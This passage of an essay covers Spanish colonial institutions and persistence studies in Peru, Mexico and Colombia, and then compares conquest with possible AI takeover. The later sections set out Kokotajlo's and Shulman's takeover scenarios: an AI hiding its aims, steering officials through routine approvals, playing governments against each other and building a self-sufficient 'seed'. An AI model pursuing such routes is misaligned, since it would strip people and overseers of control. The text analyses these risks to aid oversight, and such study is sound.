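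But so many conditions favored the encomienda in Yucatán that this case alone cannot show which mattered most. The drought test does not help, because Garfias and Sellars had to leave out the region for lack of usable tree rings.

### Other explanations

Garfias and Sellars found that the Crown took over encomiendas faster in places that had fewer people left. If it had only wanted revenue, it would have taken the richest and most populous ones first. The Crown also did not move early against Yucatán's encomenderos, as it should have if it was mainly worried about powerful subjects. It might also have kept encomenderos on distant frontiers because its control there was weak. This probably explains part of the pattern, but population loss still mattered after Garfias and Sellars adjusted for distance from Mexico City.

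Garfias and Sellars (2024) later proposed another explanation in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, where they argue that a ruler centralizes where he can observe what people produce. If he can't, a salaried collector can steal the revenue and blame a bad harvest, so the ruler may do better by giving a local lord a share and leaving him alone. In a 2021 draft, Sellars and Garfias test this using silver mining. Refiners in Mexico began using mercury in the 1550s, and its sale became a royal monopoly, so officials could estimate a mine's output from the mercury its owner bought.

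In 2017, Garfias and Sellars interpreted faster centralization in mining districts as a sign that encomenderos there had better opportunities than defending their tribute. But the Crown might have moved faster in those districts because it could see the silver. Both explanations could be true, so direct rule in mining districts is not strong evidence for either.

Spanish rule may have contributed more to the population collapse than the theory suggests. Stanford University's *Colonialism, Epidemics, and Resilience* describes research by Alberto Díaz-Cayeros on Tepetlaoztoc, the town whose painters recorded their encomenderos' demands. He connects the deaths to what the Spanish took from people, and challenges the view that they died simply because they had no immunity to European diseases. If he is right, some encomenderos helped cause the population loss that made them less useful to the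 king.

Rulers can also outgrow their intermediaries without such a disaster. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of eastern Congo, finds that armed groups first govern through village chiefs, who help make the groups seem legitimate. Over time, the groups begin to collect some taxes themselves and replace the chiefs in administering justice.

The causes differ, but in both places indirect rule was cheap at first, and rulers replaced it where and when they could govern without it. Encomenderos had supplied the Crown with soldiers, information and tax collection that it could not yet pay for. The Crown could do without them sooner in the Valley of Mexico, where it had officials and little fear of revolt, than in Yucatán.

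### The corregidores' forced sales

The Crown replaced encomenderos with corregidores, whom it could dismiss, but the corregidores also made money from the people they governed. Their salaries were low, and most held office for only a few years. From the second half of the seventeenth century the Crown sold many of the posts at auction, so a new corregidor often arrived in debt and had to recover the price before his term ended.

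Many did this through the forced sales that set Peruvian communities against their kurakas. The Spanish called the practice *repartimiento de mercancías*, or distribution of goods, which was separate from the labor draft of similar name. A corregidor in Peru typically got the goods on credit from merchants. He was also the local judge and tribute collector, so a family that refused to buy had to complain to his superiors, perhaps hundreds of miles away. The Crown legalized the practice in the 1750s and set quotas and prices for each province, but many corregidores exceeded them.

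In southern Mexico, officials more often advanced money and collected cochineal dye or cloth later. The historian Jeremy Baskes has argued that many peasants in Oaxaca accepted these advances voluntarily because nobody else would lend to them. That may explain part of the trade there, but it fits poorly with households in Peru that had to buy mules they did not want.

It is hard to say whether a town was better off under a corregidor than under an encomendero. An encomendero who expected to leave his grant to his children had some reason to keep people alive and paying tribute, although the record of the early encomiendas suggests this was often not enough. A corregidor with a five-year term had less reason to care what happened after he left. But he could not legally claim a town as his family's property, and the Crown could remove him without a war.

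The sales helped provoke Túpac Amaru II's revolt in 1780, and officials in Lima abolished them within weeks of its start. In 1784 the Crown replaced Peru's corregidores with intendants, who governed larger provinces, and subdelegates, who ran the districts under them. It made the same change in Mexico in 1786. The subdelegates received a few percent of the tribute they collected, which was seldom enough to live on, and many of them kept trading illegally with the towns.

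## Long-run effects on the communities

When Spain lost Peru in the 1820s, the encomienda had been gone for about a century and the mita for about ten years. Economists disagree about whether the communities that supplied the labor are still worse off.

### The edge of the mita area

The Spanish drafted men from highland communities within reach of Potosí and Huancavelica. High, remote land might be poor today with or without a draft, so simply comparing places that sent men to the mines with places that did not would be misleading. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of the mita area's boundary, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Communities just inside the boundary owed a seventh of their men, and those just outside owed none. If the land and people were otherwise alike, a sudden difference in living standards at the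 boundary is probably an effect of the draft.

The method works only where nothing else changes at the boundary. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude, climate and crops change too, so Dell used only the stretch that crosses the highlands of southern Peru. Within 50 kilometers of that stretch, the average elevation is 4,117 meters inside the mita area and 4,096 meters outside. Just before the draft began, Toledo's officials set each community's tribute by what they thought it could pay, and the rates were nearly the same on both sides.

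People on both sides had also lived under the Incas and then under encomenderos. Dell's comparison can therefore show what the mining draft added to the other burdens of colonial rule, but not what the conquest as a whole did to people.

In simplified form, she estimated

*living standard* = *γ* × *mita* + *f*(*location*) + other factors,

where *mita* is 1 inside the area and 0 outside. The function *f* lets living standards rise or fall gradually across the region, and *γ* is the jump at the line. Since the answer depends on the shape of *f*, Dell tried several versions. These are her main results for districts within 50 kilometers of the line, with consumption converted from logarithms:

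| Location measured by | Household consumption inside the area | Stunted children inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 28% lower | 8.7 percentage points more |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower | 7.8 points more |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower | 6.4 points more |

Dell summarizes the effects as about 25% lower consumption and a rise of 6 percentage points in stunting (being far shorter than normal for one's age). About 40% of the region's children were stunted. The consumption estimates come from a 2001 survey of only 1,013 households in 52 districts, and the first of them is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The height data cover about 100,000 schoolchildren aged six to nine and are more convincing.

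### Haciendas and roads

The mita's effect has lasted two centuries after the draft ended, and Dell's explanation begins with haciendas, large private estates with their own resident workers. Landowners did not want to give up their workers for a year in the mines, so they competed with the state for labor. Dell argues that the Crown therefore kept haciendas out of the mita districts and protected communal land there. In 1689 a typical mita district had only one hacienda, about 11 fewer than she estimates it would have had without the draft.

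Communal land lost its protection after independence, when Peru abolished communal tenure in 1821 without giving peasants enforceable titles. As land values rose, aspiring landowners took peasant land through the courts or by violence, and revolts and cattle theft followed. Outside the mita area, landowners had held secure property since the seventeenth century. Dell thinks this security gave them a reason to invest in public goods, and they had the political connections to get roads built.

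The road data fit this account. Mita districts have about 20 meters of regional road per square kilometer, and Dell estimates that they would have roughly 30 meters more without the draft's effect. Farmers inside the area are also less likely to sell any of their crops, by an estimated 7 to 22 percentage points depending on how she adjusts for location. The schooling data fit less well, since literacy was lower inside the area in 1876 but Dell found little sign of a difference in education today.

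The result suggests that people are better off today where large estates dominated. In Dell's view, the realistic alternative to estates in Peru was a peasant community under a state that took its labor and later failed to protect its land. She does not claim that estates are good for development in general. A region of small farmers with secure titles might have done better than either the estates or these communities.

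### Abad and Maurer's 500 settlements

Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history?*, reached a different conclusion about the same country. They studied 500 of the native settlements that Toledo's inspectors listed in what is now Peru, and recorded which had been subject to the encomienda or the mita. They followed each settlement's population through the colonial period, then looked at its population, landownership, literacy, roads and night-time lights in later centuries. The lights, which satellites can measure, are a rough indicator of economic activity.

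Communities subject to forced labor lost population relative to the others during its first century. They then recovered, and the difference had nearly disappeared before the colonial period ended. Abad and Maurer found the same pattern for the encomienda and the mita separately, and found no lasting effect on the later outcomes they measured. Because the Spanish might have chosen communities that were already different, Abad and Maurer also used an instrumental variable, as Garfias and Sellars did with drought.

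They attribute the recovery to the decay of forced labor and above all to migration, which mixed people from subject and exempt communities. After several generations, the residents of a place that had once owed workers might descend mostly from people who had never owed any, and the reverse could be true a few miles away. Dell's own evidence shows how common migration was. In parish records from 1689, 35% of people in 15 mita districts had ancestors whom the Spanish had assigned to some other district, as did 52.5% of people in 14 exempt districts.

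Migration could also hide a lasting effect. If the draft drove people into exempt communities until families everywhere had too little land, incomes would be lower across Peru, but comparing communities would show no difference. Abad and Maurer acknowledge this, and say that only comparisons between countries could test for an effect on Peru as a whole.

### Whether both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things. Dell looked only at the mining draft in one part of southern Peru, where communities mostly kept sending men rather than paying silver. If the draft's effects lasted there but faded elsewhere, Abad and Maurer's national average might miss them. Night-time lights are also not a good measure of what a family eats, especially in villages with little electricity.

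Dell's explanation also applies to whole regions. If landowners got a road built, it would have served every village along it, whether or not the village had sent men to Potosí. A comparison between neighboring settlements could therefore find no difference even if the mita had held back a whole province.

But the studies contradict each other about the boundary. Dell took the list of provinces subject to the mita from an eighteenth-century viceroy's report and the modern historian Thierry Saignes, and counted every modern district in those provinces as subject. Abad and Maurer object that a colonial province was a group of people more than a fixed area, so its borders moved when its people did. Saignes had warned that the units that sent workers did not always match the administrative provinces. When Abad and Maurer mapped individual settlements, they found subject and exempt communities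 intermixed, with no clear line between them. Dell read their paper before publication and disagreed with their interpretation.

If they are right, Dell put some districts on the wrong side, but random mistakes like these would make a real effect look smaller. If the draft lowered consumption by 25% and a fifth of the districts on each side belonged on the other, the average gap across the line would be only 15%. Misclassification alone therefore cannot explain the large gap Dell found. Something else would have to differ between the two sides, such as access to Cusco's markets. Dell left the city out of the comparison, which made the gap smaller, but nearby villages could still have benefited from trading there.

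Abad and Maurer also question the mechanism Dell proposes. They know of no historian who claims that haciendas made their tenants better off, and they say the histories Dell cites do not describe a policy of keeping estates out of the mita area to protect the draft. Using her boundary, they reproduced her result on education, but her result on roads did not hold up with different data. They add that her sources on banditry and revolt covered only places inside the mita area, so they allow no comparison with places outside it. Later work partly fills that gap. According to Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, Huaroto and Gallego compared both sides of the boundary and found more unrest inside the mita area, in the late eighteenth century and again in recent decades.

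The evidence that people are poorer on one side of Dell's line is stronger than the evidence that the mita caused this. Abad and Maurer used settlement data, which are better suited to identifying who actually served, but they did not measure consumption or children's heights, the outcomes for which Dell found the clearest harm to people.

### Lost surnames

Colonial population counts are a poor guide to how many people the mita killed or drove away, because local officials hid workers from the state to keep their labor for themselves. *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?* (Carpio and Guerrero 2021) looks for evidence of these losses in the surnames on Peru's 2011 electoral roll. Native Peruvians had no surnames before the Spanish baptized them, and since then children have taken their father's. When the last family with a surname dies out or leaves a district, the name disappears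 there and does not return even if the remaining families have more children.

Near Dell's boundary, mita districts have about 37.5% fewer surnames than exempt ones (47 log points). The gap is about 48% for surnames that exist in only one district. Carpio and Guerrero treat the 37.5% figure as a minimum for the population loss. A district's population is its number of surnames times the average number of people with each surname. A disaster that eliminates some families will usually shrink the surviving ones too, so population should fall by a larger percentage than the number of surnames.

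This reasoning works better for deaths than for migration. Suppose two districts have 100 different surnames each, and 20 whole families move from the first to the second. The first now has 80 surnames, a third fewer than the second's 120, although only a fifth of its families have left and nobody has died. Men fled the mita in large numbers, so some of the gap probably consists of families who survived outside the mita boundary.

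Surnames also can't show exactly when the loss happened. Carpio and Guerrero checked three later migrations and found no difference between the two sides of the mita boundary, which suggests that the gap arose while the mita was in force. This agrees with Abad and Maurer's finding that forced labor reduced the population at first. It could also fit a later recovery, since a few surviving families can repopulate a district without restoring its lost surnames. But Carpio and Guerrero report that mita districts near the boundary still have 42 to 47% fewer people than exempt ones, which is hard to reconcile with a full recovery in that area.

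Guardado argues that the losses changed who was left, because poorer people died and fled at higher rates than the exempt nobles and had fewer children. Inca noble surnames were more common inside the mita area than outside it in colonial baptism records, and they still are. The gap in living standards between native and other residents is also smaller there. Suppose a village has two families with an income of 200 and eight with 100, an average of 120. If four of the poorer families leave, the average rises to 133, though no one who stayed is any richer. Averages for today's residents can therefore understate the harm the draft did to the people who once lived there.

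This also complicates Dell's result. If the people who stayed were better off than those who left, the mita area should look richer than it otherwise would, yet she found it poorer. Either the harm to those who stayed outweighed the effect of the departures, or the two sides of the mita boundary differ for some other reason.

### The encomienda in Colombia

Colombian municipalities that had an encomienda in 1560 have higher incomes today than those that did not, Duarte Escobar, Faguet and colleagues (2026) found in *Encomienda, the Colonial State, and Long-Run Development in Colombia*. These municipalities also have more schooling and tax revenue, and lower poverty and infant mortality. But Duarte Escobar and colleagues say that the encomienda killed many native people and drove others into a nomadic life.

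They attribute the result to the government that came with the encomienda. Encomenderos needed local officials and public works, mostly for their own purposes, and these institutions remained after the grants ended. Places without encomiendas often had no local government for centuries.

The Colombian result differs from Dell's largely because the comparison groups differ. The exempt districts in southern Peru still had priests, tribute collectors and often a hacienda, so Dell compared people who bore an extra burden with others under the same colonial state. Many of the Colombian municipalities without encomiendas had hardly any state presence. The encomienda could have harmed the people it covered and still have given their district a government that was useful to later residents.

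The main difficulty with this study is that conquerors wanted encomiendas where there were many people to work and fertile land to feed them, and such places might have prospered anyway. Duarte Escobar and colleagues reconstructed where the conquerors went by calculating the easiest route through Colombia's terrain, which could help separate the effect of an encomienda from the advantages a place already had. But a route that was easy for an army in the 1530s would often have been easy for merchants later, and trade could also have made the places along it richer.

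During Toledo's resettlement in Peru in the 1570s, his officials sometimes put several ethnic groups into one new town. Artiles (2026), in *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, finds that such towns do better today where the groups had a history of exchanging crops among themselves. The policy's long-run effects therefore seem to have depended on the customs people brought with them.

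### Why nearby places can mislead

Studies like these, often called persistence studies, share a statistical weakness. Neighboring districts have similar soil, weather, markets and roads, so they tend to be rich or poor together. A standard test that treats each district as independent evidence will therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. Historical institutions also usually covered blocks of neighboring districts, and such a block can easily coincide with a richer or poorer region by chance.

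A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If districts come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between two districts in the same group is *ρ*, the variance of their average is larger than the standard test assumes by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 100 districts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 100 districts then contain only as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, should be about 1.9 times as large. A result that looked very secure at three standard errors from zero would be only about 1.6 away and could easily be due to chance.

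The economist Morgan Kelly made this criticism prominent in 2019 with *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. He replaced the historical variables in published studies with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. These often explained modern outcomes at least as well as the real history did.

Dell's method gives some protection, because *f* absorbs gradual changes across the region and she compares districts close to the line. When she compared elevation on the two sides, she also corrected for resemblance between neighbors, which made the standard error about 1.9 times as large within 50 kilometers of the line. For consumption and stunting, she allowed people in the same district to resemble one another but treated neighboring districts as independent. If those standard errors grew by the same factor, none of the results in the table above would be significant at the usual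 5% level. This is only an illustration, since living standards may vary less smoothly than elevation, but it shows that the significance of the results depends on the assumption that neighboring districts are independent. The Inca road study deserves similar caution.

### The gap in newer surveys

Agüero and Campanario retested Dell's consumption result with household surveys from every year between 2001 and 2019. Their sample had 239 districts within 100 kilometers of the mita boundary, compared with Dell's 71, and about 25 times as many households. By Dell's measure, consumption was 29.9% lower among households inside the mita area, a slightly larger gap than she had reported. The yearly estimates stayed near 30%, although Peru's poverty rate fell by more than half in that time.

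The gap in 2001 was therefore not an accident of one small survey. But Agüero and Campanario used the same boundary as Dell and also treated neighboring districts as independent, so their test resolves neither Abad and Maurer's objection nor Kelly's. The extra years of data add less evidence than the number of households suggests, because a district that was poor in 2001 for reasons unrelated to the mita was probably still poor in 2019.

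There are signs that the gap can close. Peru introduced cash payments for poor mothers with school-age children in 2005, and later a pension for poor people over 65. Incomes inside the mita area were 34.4% lower than outside it when such transfers were excluded, and 28.7% lower when they were counted. Counting them also eliminated the difference in poverty rates among the poorest households. There was no significant income gap among households whose heads were born in the 1990s, though the survey ended in 2019 and would have included relatively few of them.

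## Whether an AI could take over through existing institutions

Economists have mostly studied the conquests' effects on later generations. Some writers on AI are more interested in how so few people took control, and whether an AI system that began with very little power of its own could do something similar.

### Takeover as getting people to obey

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly with only a moderate advantage in technology and strategy. He was answering people who assumed that an AI starting in a laboratory would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else combined.

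His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand men, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these successes. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of overseas conquest that their opponents lacked. Their diplomacy brought them most of their soldiers. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so even on the low figure about 99% of the army was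 native.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror defeats his rivals one at a time and gains allies with each victory. He also offers people a better Schelling point, a choice each person makes because they expect the others to make it too. Kokotajlo added that an AI takeover would probably "mostly not be military".

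The essay describes a hypothetical conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. After readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. He was probably wrong to withdraw it for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the Inca ruler and a civil war was just ending when Pizarro arrived. The caveat is less important for the first stage of the war in Mexico, because Cortés had found allies and taken Moctezuma captive before smallpox arrived in 1520.

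He does not point out that the Aztecs and Incas, his American cases, both had a capital, a ruler, and subjects who were used to tribute or labor drafts. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned expeditions that found little and starved. But the Spanish also struggled for years in Yucatán and on Mexico's northern frontier, where they found no such empire. A moderate advantage may therefore achieve the most against people who are already used to obeying someone.

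The essay makes the conquest look quicker than it was. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after invading it. By then he had captured the capital, but Spanish officials only began to set each town's tribute in writing a decade later.

### Coarse control

In the comments under the talk, readers argued about whether conquered territory is worth holding. One pointed out that the conquistadors at first left native power structures mostly intact, worked through local elites, and reused existing systems of tribute and labor. Another commenter, Pongo, replied that this gave the conquistadors only "fairly low fidelity control", because they did not speak the languages and had few connections to informal networks of power. Pongo suspected that the costs of running a state this way might cancel out the gains. A later comment on Pongo's side added that a ruler with such loose control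 cannot make a state do anything new.

Others answered that Spain had extracted enormous wealth from the Americas within a generation, while its government spent very little there. They added that empires would never have grown if territory usually cost more than it brought in.

The history supports each side on a different point. The Spanish needed only loose control to collect cloth, maize and labor that communities were already used to supplying. Redirecting people to a new purpose was much harder, and many men fled the labor draft for the Potosí mines. By analogy, an AI might need only loose control to take a share of what an institution already produces, but much tighter control to make the institution do something its members would find strange.

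Another commenter compared conquest to an epidemic. If every 100 people under a conqueror's control help him take over 110 more, his following keeps growing until he runs out of people to conquer, even if his initial advantage was small. If they help him take over only 90, each round is smaller than the last and the expansion stops. Readers objected that nobody has ever built a world empire. One reply was that communication becomes harder over long distances and that a ruling group loses cohesion when its opponents are weak and far away. Distance would limit an AI less, since it could send instructions around the world almost instantly. But it might have more trouble with loyalty, because many people would be reluctant to obey an AI.

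### Human factions

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed the comparison in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He credits the analogy to an OpenAI employee, presumably Kokotajlo, so his reading of the history is not independent of Kokotajlo's.

Shulman points out that local people made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs. Disaffected groups gathered around Cortés because he could win battles, and the Spaniards later subjugated these allies too. Shulman thinks a powerful AI could similarly play human groups against one another by threatening some governments and leaders and offering others great rewards. Each faction would pursue its own interests, and together the factions might do much of the subjugating of humanity themselves.

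He adds that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. His example is the American invasions of Iraq, where he estimates the ratio of losses at roughly 100 to 1 and attributes much of that disparity to better-aimed weapons. A faction with AI help might quickly become too dangerous for others to attack.

This argument assumes an AI that can already threaten entire countries. A weaker AI would have to rely more on offers, and the history of Spain's allies shows why people might accept them. Tlaxcala kept its own government and received favored status in return for helping the Spanish against the Aztecs. The Wanka lords of Peru did less well, but Toledo turned against them only in 1570, almost four decades after their alliance with the Spanish began. By then, the lords who first joined Pizarro had enjoyed some of the benefits. A leader who cares mainly about the next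 ten years could accept a bargain that ruins his successors.

People today also know how such alliances ended, whereas the Tlaxcalans could hardly have known in 1519 what had happened on Hispaniola. Governments that received an offer from an AI could consult this history, and some would presumably warn the others. But governments might still accept if each feared that a rival would do so first.

### What an AI could inherit

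Neither Kokotajlo nor Shulman examines the inherited institutions individually. The comparison below is an untested inference from the history.

The Spanish first inherited chains of command, and the kurakas kept passing orders down after the emperors were gone. The modern counterpart would be a company's or ministry's ordinary approvals, budgets and work orders. A clerk who receives an instruction through the usual software rarely knows who drafted it. An AI that wrote instructions for a busy manager to approve could direct many people who had never agreed to obey one. This would probably work best for routine orders. In Huamanga, communities that had cooperated with the Spanish for decades turned against them when the demands for mine labor became open-ended.

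Chains of command also depended on intermediaries with something to gain, such as kurakas who wanted to keep their office. An AI's intermediary might be an official who gets promoted because he follows its advice. He would not need to know that the AI had aims of its own. Kurakas knew whom they were serving and bargained over the terms, but an official who thought he was using a tool would have no reason to bargain. If he discovered the AI's aims, though, he might gain more by exposing it than by helping it.

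*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, interprets rule through village chiefs as a temporary arrangement for rulers who lack knowledge or legitimacy. Groups relied more on a chief when he had more power over the villagers relative to the group's own. An AI might quickly learn how an office works, but people might take much longer to accept its authority as legitimate. It could therefore still need officials to sign its decisions after it no longer needed them to explain the office's work.

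An AI would probably find existing records more useful than the Spanish did. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that large-scale economic, administrative and political coordination depends on compressing complex social relationships into simpler representations. Moctezuma's tribute lists did not record individual households, but modern payrolls and tax files name individuals, and an AI with access could read them without a khipu keeper or interpreter. The records could still mislead it if people left things out, as hidden households misled Spanish inspectors, or if employees settled things in conversation and wrote down something else.

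The Spanish used infrastructure that other people maintained, and it decayed where no one organized the upkeep. An AI would depend on power stations, networks and data centers, which people now maintain for wages. If it gained control of the companies involved without disrupting their business, workers would still be paid and would keep making repairs, at least while the AI still needed them. An AI that diverted the maintenance budget might not see the consequences immediately, just as the Spanish did not while the Inca storehouses still held food.

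### How much work people already delegate

An AI could use these institutions only if people had given it real work to do in them. The most detailed recent figures on this come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July through September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic also said its engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing AI-generated work.

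Anthropic measured all of this itself. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) explains that the filing does not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code is used without human changes. The filing also warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high figure helps its marketing.

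Claude's share of AI research as a whole appears to be smaller than its share of the coding. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). This figure is again the company's own measurement, and it depends heavily on what counts as leading.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It found that human researchers were still in control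 and that most of the gain came when they used AI as a research assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. It is also hard to reconcile with a 1.9-fold acceleration, unless much of the extra work adds little to the models or has to wait for something else.

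By June 2026, human review of Claude's code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose an engineer can carefully review ten times as much code in a day as he used to write. If he becomes responsible for 45 times as much code as he used to write, he can carefully check less than a quarter of it.

Anthropic also uses Claude to review code. This may catch many mistakes, but if the same model wrote the code and has the same blind spots, it is a weaker check than a human reviewer.

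Direct evidence is scarcer outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Economic Research* classified 45% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 as automation, in which the user largely hands over the task, and 52% as augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude. The automated share had fallen by four percentage points since the previous report. These figures cover conversations with one product and do not measure how much of its work a bank or a tax office has delegated. Most institutions probably delegate much less than Anthropic does.

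An AI that does delegated work under human supervision has not taken over. Anthropic's engineers can reject what Claude writes, and the company can withdraw its access or stop using it. Inca governors likewise let kurakas choose workers without giving them control of the empire. Delegation would start to resemble takeover if the people in charge could no longer tell what an AI was doing or refuse its decisions. The figures above show that AI does a large amount of work at one company, but they don't show that people there have lost either ability.

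### Which way the differences cut

The conquistadors had to fight or bargain their way in, whereas institutions choose to build or buy AI systems and install them. This favors the institutions at first, because they decide what a system can read and do, and can remove it before they come to depend on it. But it could also make a takeover harder to notice. Pizarro could get access to Inca institutions only by kidnapping their ruler, Atahualpa, and everyone around Atahualpa knew that foreigners had seized him. An AI could begin with that kind of access, along with a legitimate account and a useful job.

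AI systems can also already read the languages and most of the records of the institutions they work in, which makes takeover easier. The encomenderos' ignorance gave native communities some protection. Pongo's objection about coarse control is much weaker for an AI that can search every contract and message in a company. But auditors can use AI to search the same records, so part of this advantage goes to the people trying to detect a takeover. Kokotajlo thinks an AI somewhat better than the rest might still succeed in a world full of weaker systems that people mostly control.

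The difference that most favors human control is that developers can inspect AI systems and retrain them. The Spanish Crown could not inspect Cortés's aims before he sailed or change them afterwards, so it had to rely on rewards, threats and occasionally an army.

Outside inspection of AI companies has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so outside reviewers with access could reach a less reassuring view on an important point than the company did.

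The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on a reviewer whom the company invited. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary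 releases by companies.

METR was also studying how fast AI research is moving, not whether a model has hidden aims. Retraining can correct such aims only if someone detects them and the institution is still willing to act. King Charles had legal authority over the encomenderos but gave way on inheritance because he needed them to hold Peru. A company or government that could not operate without an AI system might likewise be technically able to shut it down or retrain it but still put off doing so.

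## Whether an AI would need people as the Spanish did

A company that depends on an AI system may hesitate to shut it down, but an AI that took over a company would at first depend on people too. The Spanish kept local lords, town councils and labor drafts because they needed the people in them to grow food and mine silver. An AI might keep human institutions for the same reason, until it could get the work done some other way.

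### What a conquered population is worth

Patel raised this point in his interview with Carl Shulman and credited it to Shulman. He said colonizers don't usually kill a whole population, because the people are a large part of what makes a territory valuable. An AI that wanted to dominate humanity might not have that reason to spare it.

Shulman answered that it depends. An AI that killed most people would lose workers it could have used to build robots. The loss would be temporary if the AI had what he calls a seed, a set of machines that could rebuild industry without human help. A seed would have to make parts faster than they wore out, though it could be less efficient than today's factories. Suppose a seed has 1,000 machines and 100 break down each year. If the machines can build only 90 replacements a year, the seed slowly shrinks to nothing, but if they can build 120, it grows by 2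 percent a year.

Shulman thinks the threat of mutual destruction might not restrain an AI that had such a seed. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so its goals might not include the survival of any particular copy. It could start a war that destroyed nearly everything, as long as some copies and a seed survived.

He also called the seed an extreme technological demand. Chip factories depend on huge supply chains, so with current technology a seed would have to be very large. A smaller one would require technology that the AI had not yet developed.

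When Patel asked whether the supply chains would protect people in the meantime, Shulman thought they would help a little. An AI that showed its hostility early would be vulnerable, because large server farms are easy to find and governments could destroy them. But if it hid its aims, people might build the robots and automated factories for it. Shulman therefore thought the supply chain was most useful as a point where governments could regulate AI development before this began.

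### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that human institutions mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee. This is partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking, or refusing to buy from a company. But the researchers think the institutions' need for people matters more, though it is less visible. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep their support. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order to shoot.

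The economy is tied to people in a similar way. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike would not hurt an employer who could use AI instead, and people without wages would have less to spend. AI systems might also be better than human employees at pursuing whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people. The losses would then spread to politics, since a company that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying against limits on AI. Eventually people might be unable to influence important decisions or even obtain basic necessities.

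Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make this hard to stop. A company that insisted on careful human review could lose business to one that did not, and a government that held back might fear falling behind its rivals. Supporting people with taxes on AI profits, the obvious remedy, could make matters worse in one respect, because people would rely on the government for their income when it no longer needed their work for its revenue.

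Wages might give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a 2026 paper, shows why this is possible. Near full automation, labor income depends on growth in the wider economy and on two terms that pull in opposite directions:

(1 − *β*) × *a*^*θ*.

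Here 1 − *β* represents the range of tasks that still need people, and *a*^*θ* represents how much AI increases what people accomplish in those tasks. Suppose the first term falls to a tenth of its value. If the second rises twentyfold, their product doubles, but if it rises only fivefold, the product halves. People could therefore earn more even as they were needed for fewer tasks, so high wages would not prove that their position was secure.

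### States that live on oil

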